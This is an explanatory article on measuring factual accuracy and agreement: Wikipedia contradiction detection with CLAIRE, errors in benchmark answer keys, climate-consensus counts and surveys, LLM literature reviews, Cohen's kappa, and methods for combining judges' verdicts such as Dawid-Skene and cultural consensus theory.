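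CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the facts correctly on the half of the data kept for testing. Labeling every fact consistent would have been correct 59.0% of the time. CLAIRE's accuracy and F1 score together imply that it flagged about 168 of the 196 contradicted facts, but also about 119 of the 282 consistent ones. Given a random pair of one contradicted and one consistent fact, CLAIRE gives the contradicted fact the higher score 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

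A much simpler program, which searches once and asks a model for a verdict, was almost as accurate, at 69.0%, so the ten-step search adds little on this test. The main results come from GPT-4o, now an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

Many of CLAIRE's false alarms also occur when checking chatbot answers. It confuses people who share a name, as a search for Bill Adair might. It also compares statements about different years, or treats a rounded number as a conflict. In the dataset, one article equates New York's five-cent subway fare of 1904 with \$2 in 2023 money, and another with \$1.70. The annotators did not count this as a contradiction, because the first writer may have rounded up. CLAIRE also sometimes treats two people's different beliefs as a factual conflict.

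A tool with this many false alarms can still save an editor time. CLAIRE highlights suspect sentences in the browser and links to the conflicting evidence. Semnani and colleagues recruited eight experienced Wikipedia editors, who each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article without it. Without CLAIRE, they could use search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident in identifying inconsistencies.

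The sample of eight people was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. On an ordinary article, the editors would have spent more of their time on false alarms. Greater confidence can also do harm when a tool is often wrong. One editor was impressed to see 126 inconsistencies at a glance, but if half were false alarms, as in the random sample, the editor would have had to dismiss about 63. Several editors complained about false alarms and the tool's speed.

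### Why a contradiction rate is not an error rate

It is tempting to use CLAIRE's 3.3% as Wikipedia's error rate in the formula. The two rates can differ in either direction.

Usually one of the statements in a contradiction is true. Costa's correct date of birth and his incorrect age, for example, both count toward the 3.3% of facts that conflict with something else in Wikipedia. If every contradiction paired one true statement with one false one, and no statement appeared in more than one contradiction, half of the 3.3% would be false. The share would be smaller if each error conflicted with several correct statements. Some contradictions involve no error, such as when two articles define a term differently.

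But many errors don't contradict anything else in Wikipedia. If only one article mentions a minor politician's date of birth and gets it wrong, a search through the other articles won't find the mistake. It also won't find an error that every article repeats. The "no evidence" line about the Haymarket trial could have passed such a test for years, because Wikipedia's editors took it from the books they all relied on.

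The 3% in the table of disagreements is therefore only an illustration. When a model with a 5% error rate disagrees with the source, the chance that the source is wrong is 22% if the source's error rate is 1.5% and 55% if it is 6%. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, people would have to check a random sample of Wikipedia's facts against outside evidence.

### Missing citations and newspaper mistakes

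A missing citation is easier to detect than a false statement. As of September 2025, more than 550,000 articles on English Wikipedia contained at least one statement that an editor had tagged "citation needed". Baigutanova and colleagues built a system that looks for other statements that need citations, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, now runs it. A small language model uses each uncited sentence and its neighbours to predict whether the sentence needs a source. The system then scores the article by dividing the number of uncited sentences that need a source by the total number that have or need one. An article with 30 cited sentences and 10 that lack a necessary citation would score 0.25.

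The model learned from featured articles, in which sentences with a citation were labeled as needing one and all others as not needing one. It therefore predicts what careful editors usually cite, not whether a sentence is true. But its score may help a checker decide how far to trust an article. The system's first purpose was to help outside users of Wikipedia judge how verifiable its articles are.

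A system called SIDE checks whether the page cited for a sentence in Wikipedia supports that sentence, and suggests a better citation if it doesn't seem to. PaperQA2 searches research papers to answer questions. Its developers also used it to look for claims in biology papers that other papers contradict, and they built WikiCrow on top of it to write encyclopedia-style articles about human genes. A contradiction between two papers is harder to interpret than one inside Wikipedia. If two Wikipedia articles give different dates of birth for one person, an editor knows that at least one needs correcting. But two papers may report different results because they studied different patients or used different methods, and both may be accurate.

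Newspapers show human error more directly because they publish corrections. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorts 234 corrections from the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei*. In 121 cases the writer had used a wrong word, such as "Washington State" for "Oregon State", and in 79 a wrong number. Thirty corrections replaced a whole phrase, and the other four concerned grammar.

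Some of these errors are typical of people rather than models. Writers replaced the characters in a name with others that sound the same, wrote "2 tons" for "20,000 tons", or gave a price per barrel that should have been per gallon. Such mistakes account for 49 of the 234 corrections, or 21%. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one among 620 false answers from language models. The comparison is imperfect because researchers had deliberately induced more than half of those false answers. But if people and models do tend to make different mistakes, their disagreements are a good place to look for errors, since each source can be used to find mistakes in the other.

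Models are not yet very good at spotting such errors unaided. Iwamoto and colleagues made 1,200 test passages from *Nikkei* articles, most of them with a word or number changed to imitate real mistakes. They asked models to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. Even GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 52%. The task is partly unfair, because an article may contain nothing to show that a company's capital is 35 million yen and not 30 million. An editor at the newspaper would look it up, and a model with access to company records could do the same.

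### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers take the reference answers for many tests from Wikipedia, so errors in Wikipedia can become errors in the tests. Semnani and colleagues examined two such tests. AmbigQA consists of questions and answers that are supposed to be consistent with the whole of Wikipedia, but 4.0% of its examples contradict something in it. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims labelled by whether Wikipedia supports them, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported contradict something else in Wikipedia, so their correct label depends on which page the annotator read.

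One of the FEVEROUS cases concerns the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table dated the title to 1492, probably because someone copied his birth year by mistake. A test that takes its answer from that table will mark a model wrong for correctly answering "1515".

The 7.3% measures how often labels were contradicted, and many of the contradicted labels may still be right. But even a small share of wrong labels matters when models are good. Suppose 4% of a test's reference answers are wrong. A model that is always right will score 96%, and all the mistakes recorded against it will be errors in the reference answers. A model that scores 98% is less accurate despite its higher score, since it must have given some of the same wrong answers as the reference, perhaps because it saw the test or its sources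 in training.

Answer keys can be wrong even when they don't depend on Wikipedia. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a question matters as much as an error in its answer, because a model that solves the problem as written may not get the answer in the key. Epoch could correct the set because mathematical arguments can be checked step by step, but errors in an answer key for history or politics are harder to prove.

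If strong models keep giving an answer that differs from the answer key, it is worth rechecking the key before marking the models wrong, especially if several of them agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they learned from the same text.

### What Wikipedia's editors allow

Wikipedia's editors have become stricter about text written by language models. A guideline they adopted on 24 November 2025, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, only ruled out generating new articles from scratch. They extended it in March 2026, and Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite article content, because the results often violate core policies.

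Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's warning that a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition, though Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* notes that they must be fluent enough to do so.

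Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated articles is hard to enforce because some people write like language models. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors should therefore not reject an article for its style alone. They should judge whether it follows the core policies and look at the author's recent edits.

The English guideline restricts how people write articles, so it apparently leaves an editor free to use CLAIRE to find a contradiction and then correct it by hand. German-language Wikipedia is more explicit. Almost two-thirds of voters there supported a broad ban on model-written articles in February, but heise online reports that the ban exempts using AI for error detection, research and translation.

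Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales similarly distinguishes between alerting editors and editing articles. In June 2026 he told AFP that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem was still "very, very bad", as The Straits Times' *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* reports. He would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough", but he thought it could usefully alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. The same reasoning applies to a tool like CLAIRE, although he was talking about news rather than errors.

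CLAIRE's results support his caution. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts in the random sample, and 21 of them had no confirmed contradiction. A program that automatically changed every flagged fact would have changed those 21 too. For the other 23, it would still have had to work out which of the conflicting statements was wrong. If it changed a correct date to match an incorrect one, the contradiction would disappear, and the next search for contradictions would not find the error.

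## How can agreement among human sources be measured?

The Wikipedia editors who restored the "no evidence" line appealed to a consensus among historians. A researcher measuring that consensus would first have to decide whether to count everyone who has written about the Haymarket trial or only people who have read the testimony. The researcher would also have to decide whether the claim is that there was no evidence or no credible evidence, whether to stop the count in 2009 or include books that appeared after Messer-Kruse's essay, and how to treat a book that describes the trial but never discusses the evidence.

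Any measurement of agreement depends on the claim and its wording, the group, the date, and how sources that take no position are counted. Researchers have argued at length about these choices in the case of climate change, where the published counts show how much each one matters.

### Counting papers

In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) measured the level of agreement in climate research that humans are causing global warming. They searched the Web of Science, an index of research papers, for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". After removing any that were irrelevant, not peer-reviewed or without an abstract, they had 11,944 articles.

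Twenty-four volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics' arguments, rated the abstracts, seeing only the title and abstract of each paper. The scale had three levels of endorsement, for abstracts that stated that humans are the main cause of recent warming, stated that humans cause warming without giving an amount, or only implied that humans cause it. Three similar levels covered rejection, and a middle level covered abstracts that took no position. Two people rated each abstract, and at first they chose different levels for 33% of them. After comparing their reasons, they still disagreed on 16%, and a third person decided those.

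The result became famous as "97%", but the same ratings produce several other figures. The table uses counts from *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014).

| Abstracts included | Number | Share that endorse human causation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Those that endorse, reject or call the cause uncertain | 4,014 | 97.1% |
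| Those that endorse or reject | 3,974 | 98.0% |
| Those that endorse or reject explicitly | 1,010 | 97.6% |
| Those that explicitly call humans the main cause, or responsible for less than half | 73 | 87.7% |

The last row shows how much a stricter claim can change the result, but it is a poor measure of scientists' opinions. Scientists who think humans cause only a little of the warming have good reason to say so in a paper's abstract, while those who accept the usual view have little reason to restate it. The row therefore probably overstates the share of dissenters.

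The biggest difference is between the first two rows. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, and the share endorsing human causation is 33% if they are counted and 97% if they are not. An abstract may take no position because its authors have doubts, because they take human causation for granted, or because the paper is about something else. Cook and colleagues therefore emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers. The 14% who replied rated 2,142 papers, based on the full text. The share without a position fell to 35.5%, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human causation. Of the papers whose abstracts took no position, 53.8% endorsed it according to their authors. This means that many abstracts took no position because they were short, at least among papers whose authors replied.

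### An economist's objections

The economist Richard Tol wrote that he had "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation of global warming. But in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (Tol, 2014), he argued that Cook and colleagues had failed to demonstrate that support.

One of Tol's objections was to the search term. When he dropped "global" from "global climate change", he found 53,359 papers instead of 13,458, so the original search had left out three-quarters of the larger set, including 33 of its 50 most cited papers. He could not tell whether the omission made the consensus look larger or smaller.

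He also objected that most of the papers were not about the causes of climate change. An expert on carbon taxes who mentions human emissions is not an authority on what warms the planet. Among papers that took a position, 99.4% of those on the impacts of climate change and 98.6% of those on reducing emissions endorsed human causation, compared with 94.4% of those on past climates and 92.8% of those on methods, a category that includes basic climate science.

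Tol estimated from the raters' disagreements that 6.7% of the final ratings were wrong. He calculated that correcting them would lower the consensus to 91%.

Cook and colleagues refuted Tol's 91% estimate in their reply. Tol had assumed that corrections would move ratings in every category in the same way, which moved 293 abstracts from "no position" to "rejection". The raters had found only 78 rejections in the entire collection. When two raters had disagreed about an abstract that took no position, the final rating was rejection in only 1.8% of cases. With corrections that followed the observed pattern, the consensus stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%.

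The objection about relevance is better. Papers on impacts and taxes belong in the count if the claim is that climate researchers in general accept human causation. They don't belong if the claim is only about the people who study the causes, and a figure in the low nineties is then more appropriate. Both figures show a large majority, but they measure agreement in different groups, and news stories seldom specify which group they mean.

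The raters accepted the consensus themselves, which may also have biased their ratings. Cook and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed to the authors' ratings as a check. In his second critique, *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), Tol objects that they never tested whether some raters differed systematically from others. He adds that clearing up such points would establish the study as "our best estimate of the consensus".

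### Treating silence as agreement

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the count for papers added to the Web of Science from 2012 to November 2020. They included the plain phrase "climate change" in their search and found 88,125 papers. They drew 3,000 of these at random and set aside 282 that were not about the climate itself. Four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical of human causation.

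Their main figure, 99.85%, counts every paper that doesn't reject human causation as part of the consensus. If they left out the silent papers, as Cook and colleagues had done, the figure was 99.53%. The two studies compare as follows:

| | Papers from 1991–2011 | Papers from 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent papers left out | 97.1% | 99.53% |
| Silent papers counted as agreeing | 99.3% | 99.85% |

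Most of the apparent rise between the two headline figures, from 97.1% to 99.85%, comes from the change of rule, since the first study would have reported 99.3% under the later rule. Agreement does seem to have grown under either rule, though the studies also used different searches and raters.

Lynas and colleagues defend their rule by pointing out that scientists rarely restate what everyone in their field accepts. Few geology papers state that the continents move, so someone who counted only explicit statements would find no consensus on plate tectonics. The team also thinks it unlikely that researchers would publish study after study on the impacts of climate change without ever mentioning doubts about its cause.

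This argument is good when dissenters have both a reason and an opportunity to speak up, but much weaker for a claim that most authors never considered. A history of American labour unions may spend two pages on the Haymarket trial and not discuss the chemists' testimony. Counting that omission as agreement that the testimony was worthless would attribute to the author an opinion the author never expressed.

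Since four papers are too few to learn much about the dissenters, Lynas and colleagues also searched for them directly. Software found words that were more common in the sceptical papers from the earlier study, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and ranked all 88,125 papers by how many of these words they contained. The researchers read the top 1,000 abstracts and found 28 sceptical ones, 12 of them in the first 50. This method can't be used to estimate the percentage of papers that are sceptical, because it deliberately favours papers likely to be sceptical, but it does give readers dissenting papers to examine.

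### Asking the experts

A survey avoids guessing what an author's silence means, but the researcher has to choose whom to ask and how to phrase the question. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus on consensus*, collected surveys of scientists on climate change. Several of the co-authors had conducted these surveys themselves, so this isn't an outside assessment, but the comparison is useful:

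| Group and year | Claim | Whole group | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth scientists, 2009 | Human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing temperatures | 82% | 97% of 77 climatologists who actively publish |
| Members of the American Meteorological Society, 2013 | Humans have contributed to warming over the past 150 years | 73% | 93% of 124 who mainly publish on climate |
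| Climate researchers and public critics of their views, 2012 | Human greenhouse gases caused over half of the warming since about 1950 | 84% | 89% of 623 with more than ten climate papers |
| Members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 2015 | Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87% | 93% of 132 Earth scientists with doctorates |

Specialists agree more than the wider group in every row. The claims also differ in strength, which can change the level of agreement even within a single group. In the survey of meteorologists, 78% of climate specialists answered that the warming was mostly human-caused, and another 10% that human and natural causes were about equal. The figure rises to 93% when it includes those who thought only that humans had contributed something. A journalist could truthfully report 78%, 88% or 93%.

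A vague question can make the result almost meaningless. In 1996 and 2003, researchers asked climate scientists whether climate change was mostly the result of human causes, without specifying a period. 40% agreed in 1996 and 53% in 2003. When the same researchers later asked participants what they understood by "climate change", 36% chose changes "at any time for whatever reason", which would include the ice ages. In 2008 the researchers asked about "recent or near future" change instead, and 83.5% were convinced. Opinion may also have shifted by then, and the researchers had improved their choice of participants, so the new wording may not explain the whole rise.

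The choice of experts can decide the result in advance. Tol's second critique included a subgroup in which only 7% agreed, but another team had formed that subgroup from people who were publicly unconvinced. If journals unfairly reject sceptics' papers, defining experts as people who publish in journals overstates agreement by excluding some of the dissenters. A survey of published authors can't detect this, so a careful researcher will report results for more than one definition of an expert.

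Surveys of this kind are slow, and few scientists answer them. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) tested a quicker design in *Development of a Novel Methodology for Ascertaining Scientific Opinion*. Coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed the scientists at their own institution, who are more likely to open a message from a colleague than from a stranger. The scientists rated a single statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which took about ten seconds. In June 2023 the team invited 20,085 scientists and received 6,807 responses.

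The response rate was 33.9%, which Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* calls the highest ever for a large global survey of scientists. It also reports that 93.2% agreed that "COVID-19 is caused by a virus". The scientists had judged a stronger statement, that science has put this "beyond reasonable doubt". Someone who is sure about the virus might still object to that phrase, or to the idea that science proves things, so the remaining 6.8% do not necessarily all think something else causes the disease.

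Few claims in medicine are better established than this one, yet the survey recorded only 93% agreement. If a similar survey records 90% agreement on another claim, that may be about as much as the method can detect.

Most of the invited scientists did not answer. About 6,340 of the 20,085 are known to agree, or 32%. If everyone who did not answer also agrees, the share is 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone can't narrow the range. The response rate therefore matters as much as the number of responses. According to Linköping University (2025), the network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, and its organizers are looking for permanent funding.

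### Letting a model read the literature

A language model can rate far more papers than two dozen volunteers. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried this on a question physicists have not settled. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. In ordinary ones, vibrations of the crystal bind the electrons into pairs. Some materials superconduct at temperatures too high for this mechanism to explain, and physicists have proposed many alternatives.

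The researchers collected 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 17,900 in total. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms. Then GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model given 25 worked examples, scored each abstract's support for each mechanism from 0, "not relevant", to 5, "fully supportive". It gave 5,446 papers at least one score above zero. The other 70% did not address the question, much as in the climate studies.

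Counted together, these papers most often support three mechanisms: crystal vibrations, antiferromagnetic fluctuations, and strong interactions among electrons. But papers on cuprates, a family of copper compounds, outnumber those on any other family, so a single total for all superconductors would mostly reflect views on cuprates. When Cheng and colleagues separated the families, they found a different pattern of support in each.

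The pattern also changed over time. Early papers mostly attributed superconductivity to crystal vibrations. After the discovery of the cuprates in the late 1980s, support for magnetic fluctuations and strong electron interactions rose quickly. The discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride in the early 2000s brought more support for vibrations, and the discovery of iron-based superconductors a few years later shifted support back towards magnetism. Any question about what physicists think causes high-temperature superconductivity therefore has to specify the material and the year.

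Cheng and colleagues also tried giving some papers more weight. They multiplied each score *O* by the paper's number of citations *C* and by an average weight for the research techniques it used:

weighted score = *Z* × *O* × *C* × average of e^(−0.05 × age)

Here "age" is the number of years from a technique's introduction to 2026, and *Z* is a scaling constant. A technique from 2016 gets a weight of 0.61, and one from 1986 gets 0.14. With these weights, the results shifted away from crystal vibrations even for superconducting chemical elements, where vibrations are the textbook explanation. The researchers suggest that the weights bring out new interpretations that a plain count hides. A simpler explanation is that a formula favouring new techniques will also favour newer ideas, whether or not most physicists have adopted them.

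The researchers tested whether the scores were stable by rewording the instructions and abstracts, changing the model's settings and substituting other OpenAI models, using 50 randomly chosen papers. The overall distribution of scores changed little, and the largest differences came from changing the model. If the sample resembled the whole collection, only about 15 of the 50 papers supported any mechanism, so the test was small. It also measured only whether the scores were consistent, so models that misread the papers in the same way would still pass.

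Another weakness of the scale is that it has no score for opposition. A paper that argues against magnetic fluctuations would apparently get the same zero as one that never mentions them, so the study can show which ideas attract the most support but not which ones physicists have rejected.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretations, and that it treats critical and favorable citations alike. They add that frequency in the literature cannot determine which mechanism is correct, and that even the study's own authors would find it hard to agree on one.

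### When a model describes the consensus in its own words

People who want to know what a field agrees on more often ask a chatbot for a summary than build such a database. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested how well this works. One of them had led a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The review gave them a complete list of the literature and a human judgement on each article.

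When five AI tools searched for the articles, the best found 42 and all five together found 57. They found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, so an estimate of consensus from such a search would lean towards recent opinion. After the researchers logged in to a university library, one tool found 82 articles, up from 42, and another found 79, up from 15.

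Next, the researchers gave three tools all 102 articles and asked what role the Spanish plume played in each. The human review found that 18 articles discussed it in substance and 84 mentioned it only in passing. All three tools identified the 18 correctly, but Codex also classified 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34. A researcher who used these classifications to count opinions would include many authors who had only used the term, not studied the subject. The same mistake could affect the superconductivity study, although its model read short abstracts, where passing mentions are probably rarer.

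Finally, each tool wrote a summary of the literature, including where the articles agreed. The tools had instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. All three still overstated the agreement, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". One summary also described the plume as warm, moist air, although the original definition is warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. The summary had repeated a common mistake that appears in several of the articles, and it took an expert to notice.

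The test covered one narrow subject, and each tool had only one attempt. Still, it suggests that having a model rate papers one by one is more practical for readers, because they can open any paper and check its rating. They have no count to check when a tool gives only a phrase like "absolute consensus".

### Correcting agreement for chance

All of these methods rely on human ratings, so it matters how far two raters agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which both give the same label. It can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the others.

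Suppose two checkers each judge the same 100 claims, and each marks 95 as supported and five as unsupported. Their verdicts combine like this:

| | Second checker: supported | Second checker: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| First checker: supported | 90 | 5 |
| First checker: unsupported | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 claims, but they never both mark the same claim as unsupported. Two people who each marked five claims at random as unsupported would agree about as often.

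Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p* be the raw agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the example, both checkers would choose "supported" by chance for 0.95 × 0.95 of the claims and "unsupported" for 0.05 × 0.05, so chance agreement, *c*, is 0.905. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. If each checker had marked half the claims unsupported and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

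The Spanish plume test illustrates this correction with real data. Codex and the human review gave the same label to 36 of the 102 articles, or 35%. Codex labelled 84 articles substantial and 18 passing, while the review labelled 18 substantial and 84 passing, so chance alone would produce 29% agreement. Kappa is therefore only 0.09. Claude Code agreed with the review on 67% of the articles, with a kappa of 0.34.

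Cook and colleagues reported raw agreement for their climate ratings, which was initially 67%. If both raters used each of the seven levels about as often as it appears in the final ratings, they would agree by chance on 51% of the abstracts, mainly because "no position" was so common. Kappa would then be about 0.33, which is mediocre. This casts some doubt on the 32.6% figure for all abstracts, because raters often disagreed about whether an abstract implied a position. It matters much less for the 97% figure, because raters rarely confused endorsement with rejection.

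Tol calculated an even lower kappa, 0.10, between the volunteers' ratings and the authors' own, and he concluded that the data had failed their own test. But the volunteers had read only abstracts, while the authors had rated whole papers. The ratings would differ even if everyone rated perfectly, since a paper can take a position that its abstract omits. Only 0.7% of the papers were rated as an endorsement by one group and a rejection by the other. Ordinary kappa also counts a difference of one level as heavily as a difference of six. Weighted versions count smaller differences less, and with the most lenient weights Tol's figure rose to 0.26.

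A low kappa therefore does not prove that raters are careless. In the two-checker example, the sample has so few unsupported claims that it is hard to tell whether either checker would recognize one. The full table of verdicts is more informative than either number alone.

### What is part of a car?

People disagree even about statements that seem too simple to dispute. In *Towards Managing Knowledge Collection from Volunteer Contributors*, Chklovski and Gil (2005) examined the answers science museum visitors typed when a computer asked them to name the parts of everyday objects. A typical question was "a car has a piece or a part called a(n) _____". The visitors made 6,658 entries about 326 objects, and these entries contained 2,088 different statements.

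Three judges then rated a sample of the statements, from "is not" a part to "is" a part. They had received little instruction, and their overall agreement was 76.6%. A few statements were plainly jokes or mistakes, such as the claim that a chicken is part of a knife, and at least two of the three judges gave each of these the lowest rating. The disagreements arose over statements that were true in one sense and false in another:

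- Film is part of a camera, but not of a digital one, or of one that nobody has loaded yet.
- An elevator shaft is part of an elevator if "elevator" means the whole installation, but not if it means the cab.
- A row is part of a table of figures but not of a dining table.
- A tube has a hole and a torch has a flame, but people differ on whether something that isn't a solid object can be a part.

These statements leave out information that the judges needed, so telling the judges to be more careful would not have helped much. Chklovski and Gil propose adding the missing information, for example by specifying a word's meaning or noting that only some cars have airbags. The "some" and "all" labels in Dacko's knowledge base serve the same purpose.

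Repetition was a good sign that a statement was acceptable. Among statements that visitors had entered only once, 60.0% were acceptable to most of the judges, compared with 97.5% of those entered five or more times. The judges also agreed with each other more often on statements entered at least four times (85.1% of the time). But they accepted nearly all of these, so chance would account for some of the higher agreement.

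A lack of repetition was much weaker evidence. Visitors entered "a hammer has a handle" 136 times, but none of them mentioned that a car has a radiator or a crankshaft. They typed whatever came to mind, so the number of times they entered a statement partly measures how easily people think of it. A researcher therefore shouldn't conclude from a low count that contributors doubt a fact.

Experts also disagree when the criteria are loose. In the Spanish plume test, two specialists rated the tools' summaries for qualities such as accuracy and insight on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating in only 24% of cases. One specialist's ratings were almost a point higher on average, and the two ranked the three tools differently. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on what both specialists had noticed rather than on a ranking.

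Fact-checking labels have the same problem. The chance-corrected agreement of 0.62 among annotators on AVeriTeC, mentioned earlier, is well above the values for Codex and Claude Code, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Those annotators were labelling claims for a dataset, so the figure doesn't measure how far professional fact-checking organizations agree in their daily work. Two organizations may check different versions of a politician's remark on different days, and one may rate it "misleading" while the other, whose scale lacks that label, rates it "half true". A fair comparison would need claims that both had checked in the same words and a way of matching their labels. It would also have to report the claims that only one of them chose to check, because fact-checkers can also disagree about what deserves checking.

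## How are conflicting human judgements combined, and does adding a model help?

When judges disagree about a claim, someone who needs a single verdict usually takes a majority vote. But every vote counts equally, so two careless judges can outvote a careful one. And when judges vote on several connected claims, the majority verdicts can contradict each other even if each judge's views are consistent.

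### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate the second fault with a court of three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q). The judges vote as follows:

| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
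| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. He loses if the court votes on validity and breach and draws the conclusion from the results, but wins if it votes directly on liability.

Splitting a chatbot's answer into claims can cause the same problem. For example, three annotators might judge the invented sentence "One Haymarket defendant built bombs, and the group held secret meetings". If one accepts only the first half, another only the second, and the third both, a majority will support each half but reject the whole sentence. The verdict depends on whether the checker split the sentence before the vote.

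List and Pettit prove that no voting rule that meets three mild conditions can guarantee a set of verdicts that is consistent, covers every proposition and includes everything that follows from it. The conditions are that the rule accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all voters alike, and treats all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same result.

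A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. It can appoint someone to settle contradictions, or vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, though people may disagree about which claims are the premises. It can also require a larger majority and leave some claims undecided. With *k* propositions, the group endorses one only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept it. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then reject each endorsed proposition, so even if all *k* are endorsed, at least one member accepts them all. Because that member's views are consistent, the endorsed set is too.

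In the example, *k* is 3, so the threshold is above two-thirds. With three judges, this means all of them must agree, and the court decides nothing. With ten connected claims, the threshold is above 90%. A court has to decide a case, but a checker can mark a claim "disputed", which is usually better than publishing verdicts that contradict each other.

### Working out which judges are reliable

To give careful judges more weight, we have to know who they are. That is easy if we already have the correct answers to some of the claims, but often we don't. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the answers and the judges' reliability together:

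1. Take the majority answer to each claim as a first guess.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate how often each judge gave them.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges with better records.
4. Recalculate the judges' records from the new probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five judges each label ten claims true or false. Ann and Ben always give the same labels. Cal, Dee and Eve each disagree with them on three of the first nine claims, but never on the same ones, so Ann and Ben are in the majority on all nine. Ann and Ben label the tenth claim false, and the other three label it true.

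The majority answer to the tenth claim is therefore "true". Measured against the majority answers, Ann and Ben are each right 90% of the time, and Cal, Dee and Eve 70%. With those rates, we can calculate how likely the five votes on the tenth claim would be in either case:

if the claim is true: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.0034

if the claim is false: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3³ = 0.0219

If true and false were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the claim is false is 0.0219 / (0.0219 + 0.0034), or about 86%. In the next round, the estimated accuracies change to 98% for Ann and Ben and 61% for the others, and the probability that the claim is false rises above 99%, even though the other three judged it true.

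This example gives each judge a single accuracy rate. The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can also handle a judge who recognizes nearly every supported claim but accepts half of the unsupported ones.

The method works only if each judge labels many claims. It also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Ann and Ben might have copied from each other, and the calculation would still give them the same high scores. Dacko's knowledge base relies on similar circular reasoning, because the credibility of users and the credibility of statements depend on each other.

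In 1986 Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed a related method for anthropology, cultural consensus theory. An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious doesn't know the local answers in advance. The theory assumes that each villager knows some share *D* of the local answers and guesses the rest. On yes-or-no questions, two villagers agree whenever both know the answer and half the time otherwise, so

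share of answers on which they agree = (1 + *D*₁*D*₂) / 2.

Suppose villagers A and B agree on 86% of the questions, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 70%. Doubling each share and subtracting 1 gives the products of their *D* values: 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Then *D*² for villager A is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so *D* is 0.9 and A knows 90% of the local answers. The same arithmetic, which needs no answer key, gives 80% for B and 50% for C.

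The "answers" here are whatever the villagers commonly believe. If nearly all of them think that night air causes malaria, a villager who blames mosquitoes will get a lower score. The theory is therefore a good way to find out what a group accepts, but not whether the group is right. It also assumes that everyone draws on one shared set of beliefs, which is wrong if two parts of the village believe different things. Later versions allow for several sets.

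### Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?

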